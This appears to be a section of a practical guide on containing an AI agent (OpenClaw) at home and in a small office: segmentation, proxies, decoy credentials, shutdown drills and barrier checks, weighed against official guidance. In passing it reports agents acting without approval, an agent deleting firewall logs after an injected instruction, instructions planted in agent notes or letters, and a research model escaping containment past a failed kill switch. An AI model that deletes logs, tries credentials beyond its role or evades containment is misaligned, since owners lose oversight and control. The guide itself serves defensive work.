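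### Which steps to take first

The order below puts the largest benefit for the least effort first. The times are rough estimates.

| Order | Home | Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wiped laptop and separate accounts (an evening) | Separate administrator passwords, and no leftover logins on the agent's computer (an afternoon) |
| 2 | Guest Wi-Fi and the cloud folder (half an hour) | The agent's own identity with narrow permissions (an afternoon) |
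| 3 | A practice shutdown (half an hour) | Its own segment, with rules in both directions, and a practice shutdown (a day) |
| 4 | VLAN and router rules (an evening, and perhaps a new router) | Proxy with a list of permitted sites (two days, then regular upkeep) |
| 5 | List of permitted sites (an evening, then regular upkeep) | Short-lived credentials, or keys held on the proxy (several days) |

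Accounts and passwords come early in both plans because strengthening the other barriers achieves little while one stolen login gives access to everything. A family that stops after step 2 gets most of the protection with less than a day's work.

### What official guidance recommends

Governments and developers have published advice on running agents in 2026, and its main points support both plans. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, with their own identity, credentials that expire as soon as is practical, and network access denied by default. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA and the NSA, also call for a separate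 identity, narrow permissions and segmentation. They refer organisations to NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) for access control.

The sources disagree about what an agent should be allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate would limit agents to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and Microsoft thinks most organisations may be right not to run OpenClaw at all. Singapore's IMDA is more open to experimentation, but tells individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. An agent that reads a family's whole mailbox goes against both the Australian and the Singaporean advice. The home plan comes closer to following it, although bills contain account numbers. The office agent is harder to justify under the Australian advice, because a company's accounts are sensitive even if the agent enters only drafts.

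The NCSC instead matches controls to risk. Its scale for network access has four levels, from no restrictions to no outside connection, where the AI model runs locally. A similar scale for computers ends with dedicated hardware. Both plans fall between the extremes of the network scale because their agents need email and a model hosted by a supplier.

IMDA warns that a container or VM may not be enough without other safeguards. Its stated reason, a shared kernel, applies only to containers, but the advice is sound for both. IMDA also prefers a proxy to a simple firewall list because a proxy can inspect requests and limit how many the agent makes. The NCSC would start with firewall lists and use proxies where a list gives too little control.

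OpenClaw's *Security* page describes the software's default settings as conservative, while IMDA calls them permissive. They are mostly describing different things. Some defaults limit who can reach the agent. On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw accepts control connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels don't pass on messages from unknown senders. But very little limits what the agent can do once somebody has misled it, because sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the host without asking, according to another page of the OpenClaw documentation.

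The difference also affects IMDA's advice to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one powerful agent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that agents running without a sandbox under one gateway, the program that manages them, can by default read each other's conversations and message each other. An office that creates one agent for invoices and another for staff records may therefore have done very little to separate them. To do so, it would need two gateways, preferably on two machines.

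None of these documents measures how much its advice reduces the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use invented scenarios, and Microsoft works through an attack it considers plausible. IMDA reports that by late April a public database listed more than 400 known flaws in OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high severity, and that by mid-February a security company had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. These figures are good reasons to install updates and avoid unknown skills, but they don't show whether a proxy or a separate identity would have prevented any harm.

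The agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. The NCSC helped write the Australian guidance, and IMDA drew on Microsoft's experience and cites its article. The main support for the advice comes from the incidents. The NCSC expects its advice to change, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance is still to come.

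### Detecting trouble

Both rule tables make detection easier because they define what the agent's machine should never do. The home laptop does not need to contact the work laptop, so even one refused attempt is worth investigating. Some software causes harmless refusals by looking for printers or other devices when it starts. The owner can spend the first week learning which refusals are harmless, and after that the router can send an alert for any new kind of refusal.

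The records have to be stored where the agent can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an update agent that deletes firewall logs, which its permissions allow, because a malicious insider has added the request to an ordinary instruction. IMDA notes that OpenClaw's own log goes by default into a temporary folder, which the computer empties at every restart. In the home plan, the router keeps the connection log. In the office plan, the log store also receives copies of the agent's action records, which the agent's computer can't edit or delete.

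A decoy credential is a fake password or key that opens nothing and alerts the owner when someone tries it. The office could put a false login for the file server in a settings file on the agent's computer and have the server send an alert if anyone uses it. No legitimate task needs this login, so false alarms should be rare. The decoy would also catch an agent that tried the login only to finish its work, which the office would want to know about. Free services such as Canarytokens supply similar fake cloud keys. If the network rules block the cloud service, an attempt to use the key from the agent's machine will appear as a refused connection instead of an alert, but the key can still trigger an alert if a thief tries it elsewhere.

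A decoy can't reveal an intruder who uses only the agent's real credentials on the services it normally uses, so the bookkeeper still has to compare the day's draft invoices with the originals.

### Shutting the agent down

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to release. Its methods include a central system that can stop any model running in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if the control system fails.

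The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act. In July, OpenAI staff took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping a test, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. OpenAI now also stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

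A small office can't monitor an agent around the clock, but it can run the agent only when someone is there. The NCSC suggests running experiments in office hours at first. If the router connects the agent's segment only from 8 am to 6 pm on weekdays, the agent is online for 50 of the week's 168 hours, and a problem that starts late on Friday can't continue all weekend. The plan also includes a version of OpenAI's second safeguard. If the proxy fails, the agent's computer loses internet access because rule 4 blocks every other route.

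When something does go wrong, the owner should work in this order:

1. Turn off the agent's network at the router, or unplug its cable. Switching off the power at the wall isn't enough for a laptop, which keeps running on its battery.
2. From another device, cancel the agent's key for the AI model and every other key, token and session it holds.
3. Change the passwords of the agent's accounts, and check for forwarding rules or connected apps that the owner didn't add.
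4. Save the logs, then wipe the machine.

Disconnecting comes first because a machine that is still online can request new credentials as fast as the owner cancels the old ones. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* page similarly tells operators to stop the program, close outside access and block risky messages before changing credentials. The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's program may not be enough, and wants owners to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model too.

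Restoring an agent from a backup can also restore a compromise. Microsoft explains that a copy of OpenClaw's workspace folder leaves out the credentials, while a copy of the whole OpenClaw folder includes them. The workspace copy is safer to keep, but it still contains the agent's saved notes, where an attacker may have planted instructions. The owner should choose a copy made before the compromise and read the notes before restoring it.

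Owners also need to practise disconnecting the agent and cancelling its keys. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model at OpenAI escaped from a restricted training environment in September 2026 and that the kill switch failed. A family can keep a printed list of the agent's accounts, with instructions for cancelling each one, and time a practice run. Disconnecting should take a minute or two. If cancelling the keys takes more than half an hour, the agent probably has too many keys.

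### Checking that the barriers work

IMDA recommends trying actions that the rules forbid, because a setting may have no effect. Each check below is harmless on a network the owner controls.

| Check | Result if the plan works |
|---|---|
| Open the storage box's or file server's settings page from the agent's machine | No reply |
| Open the router's settings page from the agent's machine | No reply |
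| Visit an unlisted website from the agent's machine | Refused |
| Open the agent's control panel from a phone on the main network | No reply |
| Open the payroll folder with the office agent's account | Refused |
| Ask the agent to delete a test file that needs approval, then refuse | The file remains |
| Try the decoy login from another PC | An alert arrives within minutes |

The owner should first open the storage box's page from a phone on the main network, then try from the agent's laptop. If the page loads on the phone but not on the laptop, the rule works. If it loads on neither, the storage box may be switched off. The work laptop is a poor target for this check because it refuses most requests anyway.

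Most routers have a separate address on each network, and the settings page may load at one but not the other, so the owner should try both. The owner should also run the website check twice, once in the browser and once from a command shell with the proxy setting turned off. A program that ignores the proxy should get no connection. If the home uses IPv6, the owner should repeat the checks with the IPv6 addresses.

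OpenClaw has one command that shows how far the agent is sandboxed and another that checks OpenClaw's own configuration for risky settings. Neither is a substitute for testing the router's rules. OpenClaw's *Browser control* page likewise describes the filter in the agent's browser as an extra layer, not a network firewall.

The full set takes perhaps half an hour. Owners should repeat it after any change to the router and after updates to the router or the agent, because updates can change settings unnoticed.

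### What the plans cost in usefulness

The home agent can no longer find last year's boiler receipt on the storage box, print a permission slip or reply to the school from a parent's email address. When the family changes electricity company, the new bills won't reach the agent until a parent adds the sender. If rule 5 is in place, a parent also has to download any document that arrives as a link.

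Isolation is less inconvenient for the office, because its agent does the same work every day. Staff still can't check on the agent from their desks, a person has to change suppliers' bank details, and invoices that arrive on Friday night wait until Monday. If three of the day's 30 invoices are links to unlisted sites and each takes someone two minutes to download, that adds six minutes of work a day, or 25 hours over 250 working days.

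IMDA describes this as an unavoidable trade-off between safety and helpfulness, which owners should make deliberately rather than by leaving the default settings in place. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests considering whether a task needs an agent. For the family, an ordinary mail rule that saves attachments from known senders would handle much of the task. It couldn't give the files sensible names or flag a bill due on Friday, but hidden text in a letter couldn't change what it does.
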